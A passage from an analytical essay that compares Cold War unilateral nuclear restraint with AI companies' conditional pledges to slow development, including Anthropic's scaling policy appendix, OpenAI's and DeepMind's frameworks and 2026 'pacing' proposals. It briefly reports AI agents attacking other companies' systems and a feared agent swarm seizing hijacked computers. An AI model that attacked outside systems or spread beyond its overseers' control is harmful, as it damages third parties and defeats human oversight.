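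The payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma show what a lab gives up by being this patient. Suppose both labs are racing, with δ = 0.9. If A holds back alone for m rounds, it gets 0 in each instead of 1. If B then joins permanently, A gets 3 a round instead of 1. The attempt is worthwhile for A if the chance that B will join is at least (1 − δᵐ)/(2δᵐ), which is about 6 per cent for one round and 35 per cent for five. B gets 5 a round while it races alone, so it has reason to delay joining. Osgood proposed making each step small, which limits both A's loss and B's gain from delay.

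The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the months after Kennedy's speech as a real-world test of such a plan. The Soviet government stopped jamming American broadcasts and dropped its objections to United Nations observers in Yemen, and the United States stopped opposing full status for Hungary's UN delegation. The two governments signed an agreement in June to set up a direct communications "hot line", and in the autumn Kennedy approved the sale of wheat to the Soviet Union. The exchange had slowed by the time Kennedy died in November. The sequence fits Osgood's plan, but relations had been improving since the missile crisis, so some of these steps might have happened without the speech.

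### Gorbachev's unanswered moratorium

Mikhail Gorbachev kept up one-sided restraint for longer than Kennedy had to. On 28 July 1985 he declared that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped as well. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, reports that the United States carried out more than 20 tests over the next 19 months, yet Gorbachev extended his moratorium four times. In effect, he was ignoring his own condition. He ended the moratorium in February 1987, after the first American test of that year.

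President Ronald Reagan's officials remembered 1961 and, according to Jack Matlock, who worked on Soviet affairs at the White House, were determined "never to be taken in again". They also believed that the Soviet Union had hurried through an unusual number of tests just before the moratorium. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had finished testing and were asking the Americans not to catch up. Gorbachev added to the suspicion by sending Reagan a private letter and announcing the moratorium publicly the next day, which Matlock called the usual Soviet procedure when Moscow expected no agreement. Just before Gorbachev's announcement, the White House rushed out its own public invitation for Soviet experts to visit the Nevada test site, which the Soviet news agency dismissed as a distraction.

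The stated American objection was verification, and Gorbachev tried to address it. In December 1985 he offered to admit American inspectors if the United States joined the moratorium. Time reported that the offer had persuaded Reagan to reconsider his refusal even to discuss a test ban. In the summer of 1986 Gorbachev let American scientists from a private environmental group set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. But in the same month as the inspection offer, Reagan signed a directive saying that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. The country was halfway through building a new generation of missiles and bombers. Some officials also thought Gorbachev's real target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme for shooting down missiles, and Soviet planning papers for the 1986 Reykjavik summit suggest that this was at least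 part of the aim. Reagan's main argument against a ban was that nobody could improve nuclear weapons without tests. Gorbachev gave the same reason in favour of a ban, and repeated it when he extended the moratorium in August 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*.

In 1985, the United States therefore preferred to keep testing even if the Soviet Union verifiably stopped. Better inspection makes a conditional promise possible only for a government that wants mutual restraint.

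The moratorium did have some results. American and Soviet experts began meeting on testing in July 1986 and measured each other's explosions in 1988. This work led to the 1990 ratification of two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground tests. Scholars cited by Bidgood and Revill also credit Gorbachev's persistence with weakening Western distrust, although the West gained many other reasons to trust him in those years.

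Gorbachev made faster progress once he dropped his condition on missile defence. At Reykjavik he had refused deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless the United States kept its missile-defence tests out of space for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit failed. The Arms Control Association's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* recounts that Gorbachev's technical advisers argued the Soviet Union could counter such defences at much lower cost. In February 1987 he agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately, and in December the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

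### The cuts of 1991

The largest exchange took eight days. On 27 September 1991 President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, withdraw short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He listed parallel steps he wanted from the Soviet Union, but intended to carry out his own either way. On 5 October Gorbachev promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles, to bring short-range weapons ashore, and to take 503 long-range missiles off alert. He also announced a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, added further measures in January 1992.

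These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives had no agreed means of verification, but they coincided with very large cuts. According to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2018), the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the fastest such reduction in the country's history. American officials later accused Russia of not keeping all its promises, and believe it still has between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range warheads. The two countries never agreed on a way to settle the question.

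Both governments had reasons to cut that did not depend on the other. A failed coup in Moscow that August had made Bush worry about who controlled Soviet warheads. He also wanted to save money, and the US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear missiles from its surface ships. The weapons had also lost much of their purpose with the end of the Warsaw Pact. Sokov and Potter explain in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that Moscow's main concern was control over short-range weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's cuts would save about 11 billion roubles. Some senior Soviet officials doubted Bush's sincerity and had to be persuaded, so reciprocity probably affected how quickly and how far the Soviet Union went. But a side that would be better off without a weapon loses little if its rival cheats, so both governments could do without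 inspectors.

In 1991 Gorbachev offered the United States much the same nuclear test moratorium as in 1985. This time the offer prompted a bill in Congress to halt American testing, which Bush signed in October 1992. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since. By 1991 it had largely finished its new weapons, and its relations with the Soviet Union were far better than in 1985. Because both changed at once, the comparison does not show which mattered more.

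That halt is now under strain. In October 2025 President Donald Trump called for American tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and the US government accuses China of resuming testing. American and Chinese officials quietly discussed the accusation in 2026, according to *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026).

### Russia's missile moratorium

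The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of building and deploying a missile the treaty banned. Russia denied this and promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. In 2020 President Vladimir Putin also offered mutual inspections.

NATO governments did not take the offer seriously because, in their view, Russia already had the banned missile in place, so a freeze would have left Russia with missiles and NATO without them. In the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, the Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich replies that Russia did not deploy such missiles on any meaningful scale from 2019 to mid-2025, and that this slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat. He also notes the sceptical explanation that Russia lacked the industrial capacity to build more.

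Russia ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025. The Foreign Ministry said that the conditions for it had disappeared, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. It pointed to American plans to station Typhon and Dark Eagle missiles in Germany from 2026, and to the wider spread of such missiles in Europe and Asia. The United States had by then sent launchers abroad on temporary deployments, including to the Philippines. But the ministry described the situation as "developing towards" deployment, and Russia had promised in 2019 to wait until American missiles were actually in place. The promise also applied region by region, so American launchers in Asia would have freed Russia to deploy only in Asia. Russia's first new deployment was in Europe, where it placed its Oreshnik missile in Belarus in December 2025, before the American missiles were due in Germany.

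The promise lasted six and a half years, but Russia had set its condition and alone judged whether the other side had met it.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for a year after it expired, provided that the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea but never formally accepted it, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported handshake deal at the time to do nothing drastic for six months.

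Stefanovich wrote in March 2026 that both countries seemed to be observing the limits informally. Outsiders cannot be sure, because satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. When the six months ran out, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) reported that the two countries were not holding a dialogue. Washington wanted an agreement that included China, and a source told the newspaper that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reported that in November Russia and its allies expressed regret that the United States had not taken up the offer.

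China has more than 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China has long refused to negotiate limits until the other two make deep cuts, and equal restraint by all three would keep it in third place.

On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no limits on weapons and, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), gave no timetable. Xi Jinping's statement left out China's usual demand that the others cut first. But Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building, it asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing to do".

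### Did the superpowers reciprocate?

These episodes do not show whether each superpower usually answered the other's cooperation with its own. The political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman tested this in *Three-Way Street* (1990). They used three datasets of what governments said and did to one another, which researchers had compiled from press reports and scored from hostile to friendly. Adding up the scores over time gives a measure of how each of the United States, the Soviet Union and China treated the others during the Cold War.

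Goldstein and Freeman then predicted each country's behaviour from its own past behaviour and that of the other two. If adding past Soviet behaviour improved a prediction of American behaviour based on America's own past, the Americans were probably responding to the Soviets. Governments mostly repeated their own past behaviour, but each superpower also reciprocated the other's. Because habit is so strong, a single friendly act has a weak effect, and an initiative has to continue for some time. This supports Osgood's emphasis on persistence over strict tit-for-tat.

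The scores combine speeches, trade deals and troop movements, so a reply scored as friendly could have been a warm speech from a government that was still building missiles. Both sides may also have reacted to the same outside event, which would look like reciprocity.

George Downs and David Rocke were more cautious about arms themselves. In *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), they studied how governments try to influence each other's weapons programmes by adjusting their own, without negotiating. Each government sees the other's programme late and imprecisely and does not know what the other wants, so it can easily miss or misread a concession.

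Statisticians also have difficulty detecting reciprocity. If yearly changes in the two countries' arms spending had a true correlation of 0.3, a standard test on 25 years of data would detect it only about three times in ten. A study that finds no reciprocity in arms spending is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

Poor information also makes Osgood's small steps less likely to work. A government that ignores minor changes in its rival's forces, because they might be errors in its own estimates, will ignore minor concessions too. Bush's announcement was too large to miss, and Kennedy's concerned explosions that anyone could detect. Bidgood and Revill likewise recommend measures that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, though governments are least willing to take such measures when they feel threatened.

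### What the lasting cases had in common

| Case | Was the other side ready to give up the activity? | Could it detect a breach? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | No | Most explosions, but not preparations | Collapsed in 1961 |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes, because it could test underground | Yes | Treaty, still in force |
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985 | No | Most explosions | Unmatched, ended in 1987 |
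| Short-range weapons, 1991 | Largely | Barely | Large cuts, never verified |
| Soviet test moratorium, 1991 | Largely | Most explosions | No American test since 1992 |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 2019 | No | Large deployments | Ended in 2025 |
| New START limits, 2025 | Unclear | Missiles, but not warheads | Never formally accepted |

The other side's willingness to give up the activity predicts the outcome better than its ability to detect cheating. The 1958 and 1985 test moratoria failed even though the other side could detect most explosions, while the 1991 cuts went ahead even though it could check almost nothing. Bidgood and Revill suggest that such initiatives work better once weapons programmes have levelled off. India and Pakistan have both refrained from testing since 1998 without a treaty, after each had shown that its bombs worked. This is discouraging for a conditional pause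 among AI companies, whose models are still improving quickly and earn more as they improve.

In two of the cases where restraint lasted, governments also replaced the original condition with a firmer commitment, by treaty in 1963 and by act of Congress in 1992. The promises that failed remained statements that one government could interpret and withdraw on its own.

Seven cases cannot establish a rule, especially as they are not a random sample. Historians write about initiatives that led somewhere or failed dramatically, and forget many that rivals ignored. Bidgood and Revill warn that their three cases may not generalise. Leaders do not time their offers at random either. Kennedy made his when talks were already arranged, and Bush made his when he wanted to get rid of the weapons anyway. Restraint might therefore have followed in both cases without any promise.

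A fairer test would start from a list of every such offer, including those that were not reciprocated, and compare offers made in similar circumstances. The list would include the 2022 American pledge not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, which Russia and China have not matched, although 54 space companies have endorsed it. The event data that Goldstein and Freeman used avoid part of the problem because researchers coded ignored gestures as well as successful ones, but the data put a small friendly remark on the same scale as the scrapping of a whole class of weapons.

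## What AI companies have promised, and on what conditions

Governments turned two of their promises about nuclear tests into a treaty and a law, but AI companies' pledges to slow down are still policies, essays and signed statements, which a company can usually withdraw on its own. The pledges also depend on rivals in different ways. Anthropic would in some situations delay its models if its rivals were careful, while OpenAI could relax its safeguards if a rival was careless. OpenAI has also promised to stop competing if a careful rival is about to succeed.

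### Anthropic's promise to pause and its replacement

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. This amounted to a capability-triggered pause, since Anthropic would have to delay training or deploying such models if its safeguards fell behind.

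Even that promise depended partly on what rivals did. In the 2024 and 2025 versions, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

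On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which no longer contains the general promise. The company justified the change with a collective-action argument. The risk to society depends on every developer, it said, so if one paused to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic said the developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

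For each dangerous capability, the policy now lists one set of safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of other companies and another that it recommends for the whole industry. The two sets differ most for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer with such AI have a strong argument that neither a team backed by a leading state nor the developer's own insiders, including its chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing its models. Anthropic itself plans to log and monitor all critical development work, test its models for dangerous tendencies, research better security and publish its findings. It wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

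The argument applies only to a developer with close and careless rivals. It doesn't justify dropping the old promise when a developer is far ahead or its rivals are just as careful. Anthropic in effect accepted this by writing new commitments for those two situations.

### The commitments in Appendix A

Anthropic sets out what it calls competitor-contingent commitments in Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The wording below comes from version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and was still the newest version listed when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. A "highly capable" model is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

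| | Anthropic in the lead | Competitors have strong safety measures | General upleveling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently develop one, and no competitor will soon do so | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost |
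| **Evidence** | "Clear evidence" about all competitors | "Strong evidence" about all such competitors | "Strong evidence" about one competitor |
| **Judge** | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| **Action** | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it can | Make a significant effort to match or exceed the safeguard, without necessarily delaying |
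| **Exit** | It has the argument, or no longer believes that it has a significant lead | It matches the competitors | None stated |

Anthropic's commitment for when it is in the lead is a version of the "surgical pause" from the 2023 debate, in which the leader uses its lead to work on safety. The delay is easier to end than to start, because Anthropic needs clear evidence about its competitors before it has to delay, but it can stop as soon as it no longer believes that its lead is significant. An unproven rumour that a rival had caught up might be enough to end the delay.

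Of the three commitments, the one about competitors with strong safety measures is closest to conditional restraint, though it depends on how careful rivals are, not how fast they are moving. It would rarely cause a delay, because Anthropic would have to wait only if it were less careful than its rivals.

Both commitments therefore apply when holding back would put the company at little disadvantage, either because no rival is close behind or because the company only has to do what its rivals have already managed. Similarly, in Roussel and colleagues' model of unequal states, the state ahead is more willing to pause than the one behind.

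Upleveling does not require a highly capable model, so it could apply at any time. Through it, a rival can raise Anthropic's standards by inventing a better safeguard, if that safeguard is cheap enough to copy.

Anthropic judges all of this itself. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy and interprets it, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what that means for development. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

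Anthropic can also rewrite its commitments at short notice. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. The company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, whereas a government leaving the Limited Test Ban Treaty has to give three months' notice.

### Applying the commitments to November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in the safety documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

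The threshold is met if Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress dramatically accelerates. The second test requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at double the fastest sustained rate it saw without much help from AI, and to find it plausible that automation is a substantial cause. In the policy's example, a developer normally gains a factor of three from more computing power and a factor of three from better algorithms each year, or nine in total. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

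Anthropic adjusted this definition twice after February. In April it clarified that it meant double the progress in AI capabilities, not double researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower still without AI. The company wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR, an independent evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

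Meeting the threshold does not by itself require a delay. Anthropic must also have a highly capable model or expect one imminently. It said that Mythos 5.2 was not one, so a delay now depends on whether it expects one imminently. If it does, what happens next depends on the facts about its rivals.

| What Anthropic can establish | Commitment that applies | Does it have to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| No rival will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic in the lead | Yes, until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk or its lead has gone |
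| At least one rival will, and all such rivals can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Competitors have strong safety measures | Only if it is less careful than they are |
| At least one rival will, and at least one such rival cannot make that argument | Neither | No |
| Too little to tell | Neither | No |

Public statements by the companies' leaders suggest that no company has a lead. In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by AI company employees that the leading developers think they may soon automate AI research. In September, Amodei wrote that AI was starting to help build its successors across the industry. Anthropic would find it hard to reconcile these statements with clear evidence that no rival would soon have a highly capable model, unless it knew something the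 public did not.

The other commitment requires Anthropic to be confident about every rival near the threshold, so one careless developer is enough to rule it out. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". If a company's own chief scientist thinks that, the company would struggle to argue that it had contained the risk from an even more capable model.

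Going by the text and the public evidence, neither commitment required Anthropic to delay in November. This follows from the collective-action argument, since Anthropic doubts that a delay would help when a careless rival is close behind. But it means the policy requires a pause only when rivals are far behind or careful.

Anthropic wrote in the appendix that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April it clarified that it could pause whenever it thought fit, which it would have been free to do anyway.

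The policy requires more disclosure if Anthropic believes that the risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and justifies continuing partly on the grounds that other developers' systems pose similar risks. Anthropic must then report how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that justification plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. Similarly, under the law of war, only the highest level of government may order a reprisal. If a report on highly capable models omits important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the full version and comment on it, but the reviewer cannot stop the company from going ahead.

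### Other companies' clauses about rivals

OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, has the most generous clause. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

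Unlike most conditional promises, this one applies when a rival is winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team takes more risks when a rival is close, so a company that kept the promise would give up the race when it was most tempted to cut corners. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned and close enough. It can avoid the duty by doubting either condition, and it has strong commercial reasons to do so. The clause also places no duty on the rival in return.

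The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on safeguards against severe harm, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

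OpenAI's policy resembles the old reservations to the Geneva Protocol, because a rival's conduct loosens an existing duty. Its conditions are closer to those for a reprisal, because they include an inquiry, a public announcement and a limit on the response. But OpenAI has no duty to restore its earlier safeguards if the rival improves.

The two companies' clauses also have different effects when a company cannot find out what a rival has done. OpenAI's safeguards stay as they are, whereas Anthropic's commitments in Appendix A never start. OpenAI's clause is therefore safer in an industry where companies know little about each other, although it covers how well OpenAI protects its models, not how fast it builds them.

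The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the loosest wording. The company described some safeguards as recommendations to the industry as a whole, because they would do much less good if only one developer used them. It also said its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols. It named no test, judge or minimum standard.

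Meta's commitment also depends on rivals, though less explicitly. Its February 2025 framework committed it to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if the company could not reduce the danger. Because of the word "uniquely", the commitment might not cover a Meta model if a rival had already released one that could help with the same attack.

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, went further than his company's framework. Asked at the World Economic Forum in Davos whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, he said he thought so. He was giving his opinion in an interview, not stating company policy, and a single country could keep the condition from being met by refusing to join.

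### From the June essay to the Paris Call

In 2026 the companies began to talk about slowing the whole field, starting with Favaro and Clark's essay in June. The essay forecast that Anthropic would join a verified slowdown but did not promise it. As Quartz (2026) summarised it, several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check the others. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai took this to mean that both the United States and China would have to take part.

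The employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, now has 1,386 signatures. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. None of the signatories promised to do anything themselves, although many of them run the labs' research.

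Some wanted to go further than the text. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that labs would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing "works only if it is done internationally" and that a bad version could make things worse.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies' systems in July. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were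 too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that an extra year or two of work on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever other companies did, and asked governments to require it of the rest.
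- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify compliance.

By pacing, Amodei means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it.

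Only the commitment to evaluators is unilateral, and it does not slow AI development. Coordination would, but it depends on other companies and, in Amodei's view, on governments, because some forms are "legally challenging". Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break competition law. The companies have asked for an exemption, which Hanley and Rao (2026) call a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

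The other large labs responded within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 open letter but not joined the industry's later calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said in an interview released the same day that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis thought the direction was correct but that "the details need working through".

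None of the three specified a speed, a date or a condition, so nobody could later show that they had broken their word. Still, if the companies are in a stag hunt, four leaders saying on the same day that they want to slow down should make each a little more confident that the others would hold back. That confidence would rise more if any of them gave something up. Berkowitz pointed out that the labs still had to agree on what "slow" means.

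The next joint statement was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk and did not promise to slow down. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. None of the promises depend on who else joins.

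### The delay at the end of November

On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, put the delay at six weeks and added that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

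This pause was short and partial, but Anthropic did not make it depend on any rival. Amodei called the steps voluntary and unilateral, and the public evidence suggests that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require them. This is some evidence that the company's stated conditions do not fully describe how it will behave. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". If Anthropic's progress really has doubled in speed, six weeks now equals about three months of progress at the old rate.

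In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. A law would bind every American developer at once, so no company would have to trust the others to act voluntarily. OpenAI's leaders also called for guardrails the same day and suggested limits based on how well a model predicts text.

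The essay makes Anthropic's position on pausing less clear than it was in June. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. If every frontier developer verifiably paused, including those in China, only the first reason would disappear, so a rival deciding whether to stop could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would still follow. The essay and the June statement can be consistent if Anthropic would respond to a general pause by slowing down, which is what pacing means, but Favaro and Clark had also mentioned a temporary pause.

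Amodei also wrote that if Anthropic came to believe differently, it would stop. If he meant the belief that companies can build AI safely, this is a promise to stop whatever its rivals do, with no test for when to stop and with Anthropic as the only judge. It also conflicts with the collective-action argument that the world may be less safe if a careful developer stops alone.

More detail may follow in a policy framework on the pace of AI development, which Anthropic planned in October to have ready by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

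### Conditions that depend on China

Companies whose promises depend on other American companies can usually talk to those rivals, share evaluators with them, or ask Congress to bind them all. None of this works with developers in China, so the companies treat China as a separate condition.

In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead their rivals in authoritarian states, above all China. If they slowed down by more, Chinese projects that had not done so would pull ahead. On this argument, American companies can hold back without any Chinese restraint, but only until they have used up their lead.

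Suppose, using invented figures, that American companies lead by nine months, Chinese developers advance at the Americans' normal speed, and the Americans slow to two thirds of it. The Americans lose a month of their lead every three months, so the lead lasts 27 months. In that time they make 18 months' worth of progress, so they arrive nine months later than they otherwise would have. A complete stop would use up the lead in nine months and cause the same nine-month delay. However the companies spread out the slowdown, the delay cannot exceed their lead.

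Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. If Chinese developers do not slow down, that requires a lead that long, well above the six months that Gan assumes in the model of a monitored pause. To get more time than its lead allows, the United States would have to persuade China to slow down too, or slow it down without its consent.

Anthropic has long argued that democracies must lead in AI, and wrote in its essay on AI leadership in 2028 that they currently have a substantial lead in computing power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety, while keeping its export controls on chips. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei backs three bills, one of them on chip security, and answers the objection about China partly by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain it.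 Effective export controls would lengthen the lead and so allow a longer slowdown. But they would also give China less reason to believe that the slowdown was meant to benefit both sides, and any agreement on mutual restraint would need China to believe that.

The American and Chinese governments have so far not promised each other to slow down. Amodei's November essay welcomed American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would help the two governments explain an accident, as the Allied commander did at Anzio.

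China also affects promises that do not mention it. In Appendix A, Anthropic does not exclude Chinese developers from its competitors. If one came close to automating AI research and published nothing about its safeguards, Anthropic could not claim strong evidence that all its competitors had contained the risk. Its commitment about competitors with strong safety measures would not apply, even if every American company was careful. The Soviet test moratorium was vulnerable to France in the same way.

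### How firm the promises are

None of these promises binds a company as a treaty binds a state. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and covers legal duties, such as those under California's AI safety law, SB 53, in separate documents. Its November statement about the threshold has more legal weight because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. But that only obliges Anthropic to describe its position truthfully, not to slow down.

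The table sorts the pledges into commitments a company makes about its own conduct, expectations about what it would do, and requests or proposals that others have to act on. "Commitment" means only that the company stated a duty rather than a forecast or a wish.

| Pledge | Kind | Condition on other companies | Condition on China | Would it slow the company down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's original policy, 2023 to February 2026 | Commitment, since withdrawn | None, but a careless rival could loosen it | None | Yes, if safeguards lagged |
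| Appendix A, Anthropic in the lead | Commitment | No competitor is close | Chinese competitors count | Yes, until the lead goes |
| Appendix A, competitors have strong safety measures | Commitment | All close competitors have contained the risk | Chinese competitors count | Only if Anthropic is less careful |
| Appendix A, general upleveling | Commitment to make an effort | One competitor has a better, affordable safeguard | None | Not necessarily |
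| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Commitment | A careful rival is close to winning | None | Yes, it would stop competing |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Commitment with an exception | A careless rival loosens it | None | Only while safeguards lag |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Hedged policy | Others adopt similar protocols | None | Only while safeguards lag |
| Hassabis in Davos, January 2026 | Personal opinion | Every company pauses | China pauses, with every other country | Yes |
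| Favaro and Clark's essay, June 2026 | Expectation | Others near the frontier verifiably slow down | In practice, China takes part | Yes |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Request to the US government | None | An international effort | No |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Commitment | None | None | No |
| Amodei's democratic coordination, September 2026 | Proposal to companies and governments | Companies in democracies take part | The slowdown cannot exceed the lead over China | Yes |
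| Amodei's global coordination, September 2026 | Proposal to governments | None | China agrees and others can verify it | Yes |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Signed declaration | None | None | No |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Action already under way | None | None | Yes, by about six weeks |

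## Who moves first

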